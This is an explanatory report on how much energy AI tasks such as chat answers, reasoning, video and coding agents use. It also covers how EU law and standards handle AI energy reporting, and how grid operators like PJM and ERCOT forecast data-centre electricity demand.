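Most of the figures so far are for a short text answer. Bahi's reference values show that such answers poorly represent what people now ask AI to do. These values include the energy used by the server and the building's overhead, but not by idle machines.

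| Task | Reference value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 Wh |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 2.5–6.0 Wh |
| Answer with reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh |

Before it answers, a reasoning model generates intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens that the user never sees. Generating these extra tokens uses energy, and it also raises the energy used per token. The GPU keeps data in its memory for every token of every unfinished answer, so longer answers fill the memory sooner and fewer requests fit into a batch.

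Chung and colleagues measured both effects in their 2026 study, using a model that can work with or without reasoning, Qwen 3 32B, on a single Nvidia B200 GPU:

| | Chat, reasoning off | Problem solving, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 requests | 128 requests |
| Average answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| GPU energy per token | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| GPU energy per answer | 95 J (0.03 Wh) | 2,192 J (0.61 Wh) |

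Generating 11 times as many tokens, at about twice the energy per token, used 23 times as much energy per answer. The average across all the models tested was 25 times as much.

Other researchers have published very different estimates of how many times more energy reasoning uses. The AI Energy Score project tested models on 1,000 prompts in December 2025, and news reports gave two different figures for its main result. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) gives a factor of 100. Fortune (2025) used almost the same words a day later but gave a factor of 30, which is probably a correction. Both articles also use "power" to refer to energy.

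Yang and Armour found that reasoning raised energy use by a factor of only 3.7. They gave the same model the same questions with reasoning on and off, in 44 pairs. Chung and colleagues compared hard problems with ordinary conversation, so their factor of 25 includes the effect of harder questions, which tend to need long answers anyway. Turning reasoning on seems to multiply energy use by roughly four, and the rest of the increase comes from what people ask.

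Even that factor depends on the test's rules. Yang and Armour stopped each answer at a fixed limit, between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens depending on the benchmark. Raising the limit improved some models' scores considerably, but used up to 6.1 times as much energy. The last tokens of a run also used two to five times as much energy each as the early ones. One likely reason is that shorter answers had already finished, leaving the GPU running at high power for the few that remained.

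### Video

For video, the settings can affect energy use more than the choice of model. Chung and colleagues measured 26 to 1,160 kilojoules of GPU energy per clip (about 7 to 320 Wh). A model with 5 billion parameters used more energy than one with 14 billion, largely because its frames had 2.6 times as many pixels. The most demanding model made 129 high-definition frames.

An energy figure per video therefore means little unless it comes with a resolution and a number of frames. Differences in these explain much of the 220-fold range in Bahi's table. All of these measurements come from open models producing short clips at modest resolutions, and no company has published a measurement for a leading commercial video service.

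### Agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. One user instruction can set off dozens of separate requests to the model, and at each step the model reprocesses everything it has done so far.

In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, reposted by Skeptical Science in August 2026, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather worked out what this meant for his own use of a coding agent, Claude Code. In eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. The model wrote only 0.4% of the tokens. About 96% were cache reads, in which the model retrieves stored results for text it has already processed.

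Hausfather's best estimate is 170 kWh for the eight weeks, or 150 Wh per prompt, about 600 times Google's median for a chat prompt. The token counts come from exact logs, but the energy had to be estimated because nobody outside the companies knows how much electricity a cache read takes. Hausfather assumed that it takes 10% of the energy of processing new text, because that is the ratio of the prices, and tried 1% and 25% as limits. With these and two other published methods, the result ranges from 60 to 290 Wh per prompt. The log also repeats some entries, so a simple sum would have been 2.2 times too high.

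One person's logs are also a poor guide to other people's energy use. Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, while another analyst, Simon Couch, estimated 41 Wh for his own. Hausfather describes himself as a heavy user who often runs several agents at once on large datasets.

CLEER gives a much lower multiple than Hausfather's 600. According to the Sustainable AI Group, a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model, and a heavy agent session uses more than 100 times as much. The two results are compatible because a chat session contains several prompts, and because Hausfather compared a large model doing demanding work with whichever model served Google's median prompt.

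With agents, the energy per prompt depends mostly on how much work the user hands over at once, so some researchers propose to count finished tasks instead. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) sums up one such proposal, made by Panigrahy and Tyagi in *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026):

energy per successful goal = energy of all attempts, including failures ÷ number of goals achieved

Suppose a small model uses 20 Wh per attempt and succeeds in 5 out of 10 attempts, while a larger one uses 30 Wh and succeeds in 9. The small model uses a third less energy per attempt but more per success, at 40 Wh compared with about 33 Wh for the larger one. Calculating energy per success requires someone to decide what counts as success, which is easy for a maths problem but hard for a report or a piece of software. An operator also can't tell from its own records whether an attempt succeeded.

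Whether people chat with AI or delegate tasks to it matters for the grid because it changes total demand by orders of magnitude. Bahi converts personal use into power demand by calculating that if a billion people each use 24 Wh a day, the average draw is 1 GW. ChatGPT handled a billion messages a day in late 2024, which at 0.34 Wh each is an average draw of about 14 MW, a sixth of that of the 100 MW example campus in the first section. If a billion people each sent twenty short messages and gave an agent ten tasks every day, the draw would be about 63 GW, close to the average power of all the world's data centres in 2026. Nearly all of that would come from the agents, and the figure of 150 Wh per task comes only from Hausfather's logs.

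## Where do benchmarks and standards enter law and policy?

A benchmark has legal force only if a law or purchasing rule refers to it, and hardly any yet refer to benchmarks for AI models. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document how much energy a model uses, but it doesn't prescribe how to measure it. Older standards for buildings and servers already have legal force, although they measure little of what an AI model does.

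### What the AI Act asks developers to document

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation. These models can do many kinds of task, and include those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know this figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 amendments left this item unchanged.

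An estimate from computing resources works roughly like this:

energy = operations ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved) × power per chip × PUE

Suppose a training run took 2.4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40% of that, and it draws 1 kW including its share of the server. The PUE is 1.2.

- Chip time: 2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 6 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 16.7 million hours
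- IT energy: 16.7 million hours × 1 kW = 16,700 MWh
- Energy with cooling and losses: 16,700 MWh × 1.2 = 20,000 MWh

If the chips achieved only 30% of their top speed, the total would be 26,700 MWh. A provider that left out cooling and assumed the chips reached 40% would report 16,700 MWh for the same run. Annex XI has no rule that excludes either figure, and no rule on whether failed runs and earlier experiments count toward the model's consumption.

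The Commission can close this gap under Article 53, which lets it adopt detailed methods of measurement and calculation so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". It had adopted none when the code of practice came out in July 2025, and in spring 2026 it was still consulting companies on how to measure AI's energy use.

### The code of practice and inference

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. It includes a form with separate entries for training and inference.

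On the form, a provider reports the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, with a short description of the method. A provider may enter "N/A" if it can't make an estimate because it lacks critical information from a supplier of computing or hardware. It should then disclose what kind of information is missing.

For inference, the provider reports computation on the form instead of energy. It gives the number of operations in a task of its own choice, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and describes the task and the hardware. According to a footnote, inference is part of the model's energy consumption under the Act, but the energy it uses also depends on factors other than the model, so the form covers only the part that depends on the model.

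The footnote's physics is correct, but the result is a poor guide to electricity use. In the earlier example of an 8 kW server, the same answer used ten times as much energy when the server was handling few requests. Each answer takes practically the same number of operations in both cases, so the form would show no difference.

Providers can also avoid giving an energy figure for training. *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who followed the Act through the legislature, thinks this exemption violates the Act. His argument is good, because the Act allows estimates from computing resources when the energy used is unknown, and the same form requires providers to report how much computation they used for training. A provider with that number can nearly always make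 a rough estimate. The authorities can too, which is a point in the Commission's defence.

Few people will see the answers. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising AI, can request the documentation for itself or on behalf of national authorities, and both must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on a model have no right to the energy figures, because Annex XII, which lists what providers must give them, doesn't include energy. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation.

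The Act also exempts open-source models from this documentation unless they pose what it calls systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. Outsiders can measure open models themselves, so they need providers' figures most for closed models.

### The standard that Article 40 calls for

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the Commission has published in the *Official Journal*, is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. As adopted in 2024, the article requires the Commission to request standards on "reporting and documentation processes" that would improve AI's use of resources. The request must cover the energy and other resources that high-risk AI systems consume over their life, and the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those that face stricter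 rules because of how they are used, for example in hiring. Such a standard would govern what companies record without limiting how much electricity they use.

Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are working from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which lists ten areas for standards, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. All ten concern high-risk AI systems, and the request doesn't mention energy.

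Even those standards are late. The decision replaced a 2023 request after significant delays and set a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks later. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the two bodies took exceptional steps in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The European Commission must then review each standard before publishing its reference, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. An energy standard that nobody has begun to draft is probably years away.

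*Energy and resource efficiency*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, refers to an energy request under Article 40 as if the Commission had issued it. The 2025 request has no energy item, so the document may be describing what the article requires. It adds that the standards are not yet available and that detailed documentation requirements therefore don't exist. Companies still have no official European method to follow. The Act also provides for voluntary codes of conduct on environmental sustainability, which companies or their associations can write themselves.

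The July 2026 amendments have made it unclear whether the Commission still has to request an energy standard. They added a duty to request standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and EU product-safety laws. Osborne Clarke notes that this text may replace either the first subparagraph of Article 40(2) or the whole paragraph. Either replacement would delete the energy requirement, which was in the first subparagraph. Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, an online version of the amended article, keeps the requirement and puts the new text after it. The recital explaining the change, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, mentions simpler compliance and lower costs but not dropping the energy request. This suggests legislators meant only to add a duty, but the recital can't override the wording of the article.

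The Commission is also preparing a measurement method through a study of AI's energy use. The consultation for the study opened in April 2026 and ran until 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The study covers both training and inference. Its results are to support a measurement framework and possibly an energy and emissions label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The consultation asked companies which data they can obtain and which performance indicators suit AI. Arcep (2025), the French telecoms regulator, had already supported a common framework for measuring AI's environmental impact.

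### Which standards the law already uses

The standards with legal weight mostly measure buildings and ordinary servers.

| What it measures | Standard or test | Where law or public purchasing relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and electrical overhead | ISO/IEC 30134-2, which defines PUE, and its European counterpart EN 50600-4-2 | EU data-centre reporting and labels; PUE limits in Germany |
| How busy servers are | ISO/IEC 30134-5 | Not in the EU label |
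| Efficiency of a server | SERT, a set of test programs, and ISO/IEC 21836 | SERT in EU product rules, and in US federal purchasing through ENERGY STAR |
| Emissions of software | ISO/IEC 21031, from the Green Software Foundation | Not in the AI Act or the EU label |
| Environmental effects over a system's life | ITU-T L.1410; ISO/IEC TR 20226 for AI | Not in the AI Act or the EU label |
| Energy of a model's answers | ML.ENERGY, AI Energy Score, MLPerf Power | Not in the AI Act or the EU label |

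PUE is the measure most firmly established in law and policy. The European reporting and rating scheme uses it, and Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 sets binding limits on it. As adopted, the Act requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2 or less within two years of opening. The same ISO/IEC series has an indicator for how busy servers are, so a lack of standards doesn't explain why the European label omits such a measure.

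SERT runs small programs on a server at several load levels and compares the work done with the power drawn. EU product rules from 2019 use such tests to set minimum efficiencies for servers on the European market. In the United States, federal agencies generally have to buy products that meet ENERGY STAR or similar federal efficiency criteria, and ENERGY STAR uses SERT for servers. But SERT was built around processors, memory and storage, and has no AI workload. The EU minimums also exempt high-performance computing servers and servers with integrated accelerators. Much of the hardware behind the growth in demand therefore falls outside the best-established efficiency test.

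The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, created a measure that can cover AI software:

carbon intensity = (energy × emissions per kWh + share of emissions from making the hardware) ÷ units of work

Suppose a service uses 100 MWh a month on a grid that emits 300 grams per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity use causes 30 tonnes of emissions, and its share of the emissions from making the servers adds 10 tonnes. If it gives 200 million answers that month, it emits 0.2 grams per answer. Moving the service to a grid with half the emissions per kilowatt-hour cuts this to 0.125 grams, although the service uses as much electricity as before. Emissions per answer may suit a company with a climate target, but a grid planner can't use the measure without the energy figure.

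The newer work on AI is further from having legal effect. L.1410, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, is a general method for assessing digital equipment and services over their whole life. ISO/IEC TR 20226 covers AI's environmental effects specifically, but it is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements, so a legislator couldn't simply order companies to comply with it.

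### What a benchmark can tell a power planner

To calculate AI's electricity demand from a benchmark, a planner has to multiply the energy per task by the number of tasks, for each place and hour:

demand at a place in a given hour = sum over kinds of task (tasks run there per hour × energy per task)

Suppose a company's coding agents handle 100 million tasks a day, using 150 Wh for each. That is 15 GWh a day, or an average of 625 MW. If data centres in one region run 40% of the tasks, they draw 250 MW on average. If the busiest hour has 1.5 times the average number of tasks, the regional peak is 375 MW.

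| Term | What a benchmark supplies | What the planner still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of tasks | Nothing | Usage records and a forecast of future use |
| Energy per task | A figure for a test machine, often fully busy and without cooling | Actual batch sizes, idle machines and PUE |
| Time of day | Nothing | Hourly usage |
| Place | Nothing | How the company divides work among its data centres |

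An error of 10% in the energy per task would change the regional peak in this example by about 38 MW. If the region ran 60% of the tasks instead of 40%, the peak would rise by 188 MW. The company can change that share in software much faster than a utility can build a power line. A more precise benchmark would therefore improve this forecast only a little. The calculation also leaves out training, which doesn't depend on the number of users.

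Benchmarks are more useful to a planner who starts from the equipment. A developer may size its grid connection from the rated power of its servers, but the servers may never draw that much. Suppose the ratings add up to 100 MW, but a test of a complete server under a heavy AI workload shows that it peaks at 80% of its rating. The planner then has reason to ask whether the site needs all of the last 20 MW. The test has to cover the entire server, as MLPerf Power does, and include the most demanding work the site will run.

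### Trends, purchasing and company claims

A test that repeats the same tasks under the same rules every year can show whether AI is becoming more efficient, which a series of unrelated estimates can't. Epoch AI attributed the tenfold gap between its ChatGPT figure and an older one partly to more efficient models and hardware, and partly to an overly high token count in the older estimate. Someone who plotted the two figures as a trend would count the correction as technical progress too.

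Buyers can use benchmarks too, because models rank in nearly the same order by energy use on different machines. A government could apply the principle of ENERGY STAR to AI models and ask suppliers for the energy used on a standard set of tasks. The savings depend on the kind of work. Ten million short answers a year at 0.3 Wh each use 3 MWh, roughly as much as one European household, so an elaborate purchasing rule for an office chatbot would save too little energy to justify the administrative work. Ten million agent tasks at 150 Wh each would use 1,500 MWh.

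Companies' claims are harder to check. Researchers can run open models on their own machines to check whether a published figure is plausible for a model of similar size, but they can't reproduce how the operator batches requests or count its idle servers. The Uptime Institute (2026) notes that the same AI cluster can deliver very different amounts of output depending on how its operator configures and uses it. A benchmark can expose a claim that is off by a factor of ten, but probably not by a factor of two. To detect the smaller error, an auditor would need the company's meter readings and usage records.

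### Tuning to the test

Once a score affects sales or legal compliance, companies have a reason to improve the score itself. In 2024, for example, SPEC, the industry consortium that developed SERT, marked more than 2,600 published results for its processor benchmark as invalid. It did so because an Intel compiler, the software that translates programs for the processor, contained an optimisation aimed at one of the tests. The processors were faster on that test, but customers' own programs would mostly not have gained from the optimisation.

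An AI developer could do the same with energy without breaking any rule. Larger batches save energy but make users wait longer, so a company could report the result for a batch size whose delays no customer would tolerate. It could also train a model to give very short answers to questions that resemble the test. The AI Act's form is especially open to such tactics because the provider chooses its own inference task. A benchmark for legal use would need a limit on waiting time, a minimum quality of answers, and some tasks that developers don't see in advance.

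### When efficiency doesn't reduce demand

If AI becomes cheaper to run, people may use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose the energy per task falls by half. If the number of tasks then rises by 60%, total energy use falls by only 20%, so the rebound has cancelled three-fifths of the expected saving. If the number of tasks rises by 150%, total energy use goes up by 25%.

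Google's figures are consistent with a strong rebound but don't prove one. The energy per median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, while the company reported a 27% rise in its data centres' electricity use in 2024. Those data centres also run search, video and cloud services. Much of the growth in AI also comes from new capabilities, which people would want even at the same price. Nobody has published the usage data that would separate these causes.

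An operator with a 100 MW connection and more customers than it can serve will use an efficiency gain to answer more requests with the same 100 MW. While grid connections and chips are scarce, efficiency gains are therefore likely to increase output rather than reduce load, and a planner who subtracts them from a site's expected load will probably set the forecast too low. Efficiency would reduce the load only once the operator ran out of profitable work for its machines.

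### Models change faster than standards

CEN and CENELEC were asked in 2023 to write the first standards for the AI Act, and will have taken more than three years to do so. Google's 33-fold improvement took a third of that time. The typical task has also changed, from a short answer to long chains of reasoning and work by agents. A legal limit set in 2023 on watt-hours per chat answer would now be easy to meet, and it wouldn't apply to the tasks that use the most electricity.

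A standard can last longer if it sets the measurement method and leaves the tasks and any limits to a shorter document that officials can update every year. The standard would specify the measurement boundary, how to treat idle machines and what information must accompany each result. The AI Act could accommodate this arrangement, since Article 53 already lets the Commission set calculation methods without new legislation. Each change of tasks would interrupt the record of efficiency trends unless testers ran the old and new tasks side by side for a year.

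## How do grid operators turn connection requests into a demand forecast?

Grid operators start with the connection requests that utilities have received. They discount these for projects that will never open or will use less power than requested, then add the rest to a forecast of everyone else's demand. The discounts are large. PJM accepted 34 GW of the about 60 GW of large loads that utilities in its region submitted for 2030, according to the analysis firm Modo Energy.

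### From the developer to the regional forecast

A developer first asks the local utility for a connection, giving a site, a peak demand and a start date. If the project advances, the two sign a series of agreements that commit more and more of the developer's money. Once a year, the utility passes its list of projects to the grid operator. PJM has no queue of its own for large loads, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026), so it depends on utilities to submit them.

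PJM's *Manual 19* (2026), a presentation of its revised forecasting rules, gives this timetable for the next forecast:

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | PJM sends utilities a form for their large loads |
| 1 August | Utilities say whether they will submit any |
| September | Utilities submit their projects and present them in public (12 did so on 29 September) |
| September to November | PJM and an outside consultant review them |
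| November or December | PJM presents the amounts it will accept |
| January 2027 | PJM publishes the forecast |

For each project, the utility must state the owner, location, stage of development, permits and financial commitments. It must also give the state regulator a chance to comment, and a regulator that doesn't respond counts as having waived that chance. If a utility withholds customer-level data, PJM may discount or reject the submission.

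PJM forecasts ordinary demand separately, using weather, economic data, and trends in solar panels and electric vehicles. Adding large loads to that forecast could count some demand twice. Past consumption already includes existing data centres, so PJM (2026) removes their load from the historical data before fitting its model, then adds back the full accepted amount. New factories are already part of the economic forecast, which is why PJM turned down a request from Duke for manufacturing load and one from ComEd, the Chicago utility, for an electric-vehicle battery plant.

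### The arithmetic of the discounts

Suppose utilities report 10,000 MW of requests, and two forecasters discount them differently.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 MW | 10,000 MW |
| After removing duplicates | 7,000 MW (30% removed) | 8,000 MW (20% removed) |
| Projects completed | 4,200 MW (60%) | 6,400 MW (80%) |
| Power drawn at the peak | 2,730 MW (65%) | 5,120 MW (80%) |

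B's forecast is nearly twice A's, although none of their assumptions differs by more than 20 percentage points.

Both totals assume the sites are fully running. If all the projects open at the start of 2029 and grow evenly over three years, they reach two-thirds of their final load by the end of 2030, which is 1,820 MW for A and 3,413 MW for B. If they open a year late, they reach only a third by then, or 910 MW for A and 1,707 MW for B. For a forecast a few years ahead, a project's opening date can matter as much as whether it gets built.

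The completion rate is also less dependable than it looks, because a shortage of chips or a drop in AI spending would hit most data-centre projects at once. If A's 7,000 MW consisted of 35 unrelated projects of 200 MW, each with a 60% chance of completion, the completed total would usually fall within about 1,200 MW of the expected 4,200 MW. Because the projects share these risks, the real range is much wider.

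### How PJM discounts requests

*Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) sets out the rules behind PJM's current forecast. The main distinction is between "firm" projects, which have a signed service agreement or construction commitment, and all others. The last row applies the rules to a 1,000 MW request.

| | Firm | Non-firm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requested capacity drawn | 70%, unless the utility can support another figure | The same |
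| Time to reach full load | At least 36 months | The same |
| Years before 2030 | Counted | Zero |
| 2030 and later | Counted | Generally halved, then often scaled down to fit national projections |
| Load counted in the mid-2030s | 700 MW | 350 MW or less |

Only firm projects can affect the auctions in which PJM buys generating capacity.

PJM made exceptions where utilities had better evidence. It let AEP, a utility with a large cluster of data centres in Ohio, assume a higher draw because AEP's historical data supported it. Dominion, which serves much of northern Virginia, had forecast no more load than its signed contracts covered, so PJM treated the whole amount as firm. Several utilities had halved the load of their uncertain projects before submitting them. PJM did not halve it again, because a project with an even chance of completion would then have counted for only a quarter of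 its load.

PJM used national projections to estimate how much data-centre load could grow in its region. It estimated that it had about 40% of the country's data centres in 2025, considered that share alongside published projections from consultancies and others, and concluded that its data-centre load could grow by up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030. The non-firm requests far exceeded what would fit within that limit.

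The weakness of these rules is that they don't discount firm projects for the chance of failure. Utility Dive reports that PPL Electric alone had about 20.7 GW of potential data-centre load under service agreements in Pennsylvania in August 2026. At 70%, this comes to 14.5 GW, almost half of the growth that PJM considered plausible for its entire region by 2030. Some of PPL's load may be due after 2030, but it seems unlikely that every signed project in 13 states will open on time. A February 2026 draft of PJM's new rules added a second test for firm projects, a verifiable financial commitment such as collateral or a large investment in infrastructure.

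### Duplicate requests

Developers often ask several utilities for power and build wherever they can get it first. Under the new rules, a utility has to ask each customer without a firm agreement whether it has made similar requests elsewhere, inside or outside PJM's region. PJM divides the requested load by the number of sites. If a developer wants one 300 MW data centre and has applied in three places, each application counts as 100 MW. If the project has passed important milestones at one site, PJM may give that site more of the load. When a utility reports a possible duplicate without saying how many sites or megawatts are involved, PJM removes the request entirely.

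All of this depends on the developer's answer, since its requests will shrink in the forecast if it admits to duplicates but may not if it denies them. PJM can use the project data to look for the same owner in two utilities' lists, which helps a little, but a developer can apply through a different company in each state. Texas law requires the customer to disclose duplicate requests, as described earlier.

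Some requests fall between duplicates and firm plans. A developer with three sites may intend to build one now and the others if demand holds up. Stover and Patria (2026), who lead PJM's outside review at the consultancy Charles River Associates, try to separate true duplicates from these conditional plans.

### An outside forecast as a check

PJM's board asked for more third-party review, according to Bobbio (2026), in *Third-Party Review Of Large Load Adjustments*, and the forecast due in January 2027 is the first for which PJM has hired an independent consultant. PJM compares the utilities' total with the consultant's range:

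- If the total is within the range, PJM averages it with the outside forecast.
- If the total is above the range, PJM drops it from the average.
- If the total is below the range, PJM defaults to the outside forecast, but the utility may keep its own lower figure.

Suppose the consultant's range is 3,000 to 5,000 MW, with a central figure of 4,000 MW. With a simple average, a utility that submits 4,900 MW gets a forecast of 4,450 MW, while one that submits 5,100 MW gets 4,000 MW. The rule therefore discourages large overestimates, but it rewards a utility that can guess the top of the range and submit a figure just below it.

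Stover and Patria produce two forecasts and reconcile them. One starts from national demand for computing and estimates how much of it suppliers and the grid can serve, which sets the forecast's total. The other starts from a list of individual projects, which sets where and when the demand appears. They sort projects into three tiers of readiness and use past projects to estimate how likely each is to advance, wait or drop out. The longer a project has been in the queue, the more likely it is to fail. They also add "generic" projects for later years, because nobody has yet applied for most of the data centres that might open in the 2040s.

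Each year's demand in the national forecast depends on the limits of the year before:

demand this year = the lower of last year's forecast and last year's limit × (1 + growth rate)

If demand was 100 GW but suppliers could support only 80 GW, growth of 10% is applied to the 80 GW, so the next year's figure is 88 GW instead of 110 GW. The supply limit is the lowest of the limits set by power, chips and metals. The research firm Omdia, which assessed chips for the project, expects the shortfall in one critical packaging material to reach 40% by 2028. For metals, the main risk is copper between 2027 and 2030.

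Limited power supply is harder to account for in a forecast. Stover and Patria estimate that PJM's supply would fall about 30 GW below its reserve requirement in the early 2030s if demand followed PJM's 2026 forecast. They assume that data centres facing such a gap would wait, generate their own power or move to another region. That is a sensible prediction, but if planners used only the resulting lower forecast to decide how many plants the region needs, the shortage would disappear from their figures before anyone had fixed it, so they need the unconstrained forecast as well.

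The consultants planned to present final results on 14 October. PJM's *Load Analysis Subcommittee* page lists their forecast on the agendas for 2 and 24 November.

### ERCOT's much longer list

ERCOT has a bigger gap between requests and plausible demand. Developers had requested studies for more than 438 GW of large loads by July 2026, and the total was about 474 GW in August, around 90% of it for data centres. According to Utility Dive, the August total is more than five times ERCOT's record demand, so the record must be below 95 GW. Forecaster A's discounts would reduce the 474 GW to 129 GW, and Forecaster B's to 243 GW. Adding even 129 GW would more than double Texas's peak demand, which suggests that discounts suited to an ordinary list of projects are much too small for ERCOT's.

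Texas is now checking projects individually instead of relying on percentages. Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to new data-centre connections while ERCOT audits the proposals. ERCOT aims to file its report by 10 December 2026. The audit covers about 300 data centres of 75 MW or more in "Batch Zero", the first group to go through the state's new connection process. ERCOT will also review how data centres and cryptocurrency sites of 25 MW or more affect local communities. In April, it had counted 157 medium-sized facilities totalling almost 8,800 MW.

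The audit should give ERCOT much better evidence about which projects are real, but it has delayed the planning that depends on that evidence. ERCOT will miss its April 2027 date for the Batch Zero study, and officials said its long-term load forecast and reliability assessment might also be late.

### The latest PJM forecast and what has arrived so far

In its January 2026 forecast, PJM (2026) expects summer peak demand to rise from about 156 GW in 2026 to 222 GW in 2036. Stricter treatment of large loads, together with new economic and electric-vehicle forecasts, lowered the figures for the next few years compared with the forecast of January 2025:

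| Summer peak | Change from the previous forecast |
|---|---|
| 2026 | −2,564 MW (−1.6%) |
| 2028 | −4,414 MW (−2.6%) |
| 2031 | −1,630 MW (−0.8%) |

From 2033 the new forecast is higher than the old one. Utility Dive reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies see the near-term cuts as a sign of delays rather than weak demand. PJM's method would produce the same pattern whether the cause was delays or weak demand, because it counts no non-firm projects before 2030 and part of them afterwards.

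PJM (2026) has also compared its January 2025 forecast with the data-centre load that utilities recorded at the July 2025 peak. These are the areas with published figures for both:

| Area | Forecast | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 4,970 MW | 5,563 MW | +12% |
| AEP | 1,761 MW | 1,726 MW | −2% |
| ComEd | 546 MW | 623 MW | +14% |
| PSEG (New Jersey) | 289 MW | 255 MW | −12% |
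| Total | 7,566 MW | 8,167 MW | +8% |

More load arrived than PJM had forecast, which counts against the idea that these forecasts are always too high. But this was a very easy test, because PJM made the forecast six months before the peak, when nearly all of the data centres already existed. Forecasting demand for 2030 requires predicting what will happen to data centres whose construction hasn't started. *Data Center Accuracy Report* (Boyd, 2026) adds that the older forecasts may include large loads other than data centres. If so, PJM underestimated data centre load by more than 8%.

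PJM plans to repeat the comparison every year. The results will be useful once PJM can check forecasts made three to five years ahead and more utilities supply data. Several utilities, including PPL, had no historical figures to compare.

*PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that utilities revised their large-load forecasts again in autumn 2026, lowering them, and that a planned purchase of extra generating capacity could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW. A modest revision can have that effect because such a purchase covers only the gap between demand and supply. For example, if a region needs 160,000 MW and has 153,200 MW, the gap is 6,800 MW, and cutting the forecast by less than 4% reduces the gap to 630 MW.

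### Objections from outside

Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) added up utilities' forecasts across the United States in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*. They found that the five-year forecast of growth in peak demand had risen from 24 GW to 166 GW in three years. The report's summary attributes about 55% of that growth, or roughly 91 GW, to data centres. Based on market analysts' reports, it estimates that utilities have overstated the data-centre part by about 25 GW, which would leave around 66 GW. Even that would be a large increase, so the dispute is about how fast data centres will grow.

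World chip supply sets another upper limit on new AI load. In 2025 the consultancy London Economics compared US forecasts with that supply and judged the forecasts implausible. For example, if factories make enough AI chips in five years to draw 100 GW worldwide, and US utilities forecast 90 GW of new AI load over the same period, the forecast can be right only if the United States gets nine-tenths of the chips.

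Reasonable replies to this are that chipmakers can expand, that some new data centres will hold conventional servers, and that sites reserve more power than their chips draw. The first reply is weaker for the next two or three years than for the 2030s, because new factories take years to build. The third supports discounting reserved power to reflect actual draw, but it doesn't justify a forecast that omits that discount.

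In October 2025 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, told PJM that the utilities' combined requests far exceeded national forecasts and implied more than $1 trillion of investment. It also objected that utilities used widely varying standards for which projects to include. PJM published its cuts a month later, and its comparison with national projections at least partly answers the first objection. The new common form and the state reviews are responses to the second. But PJM still starts from the figures utilities send it, which a commentary in RTO Insider calls very imprecise.

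Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, reports that PJM's independent market monitor and several state consumer advocates want the grid operator to postpone its December auction until it has cut data centres from the forecast. A delay would protect customers from paying for power plants to serve data centres that are never built. It would also leave the region short of power if the data centres with signed contracts open as planned, because a gas plant takes years longer to build than most of the data centres it would supply.

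### Registries and continuous tracking

Most of these arguments persist because nobody keeps a complete public record of what happened to earlier requests. A registry that tracked each project from application to full operation would let forecasters calculate completion rates, delays and actual draw instead of assuming them. For example, if the registry showed that 40 of 100 projects from 2024 had opened by 2028, on average 14 months late and drawing 60% of their contracted power, forecasters could base the 2029 forecast on those figures.

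In July 2026, PJM proposed a registry of new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, which would record their location, their utility and whether they have their own power supply (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). PJM wants the registry mainly for operating the grid during shortages. From June 2027, PJM could order large loads without their own generation to cut their use before taking its usual pre-emergency measures, and would pay them to do so. PJM's members had preferred a voluntary registry that matched large loads with new power plants, but the board decided this would give too little assurance that the shortage would be covered.

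The link to curtailment should make the registry more accurate, because PJM can't curtail a load it has listed in the wrong place. It also gives developers a reason to stay out of the registry. A developer might split a 90 MW project into two of 45 MW, unless PJM counts neighbouring sites with the same owner as one.

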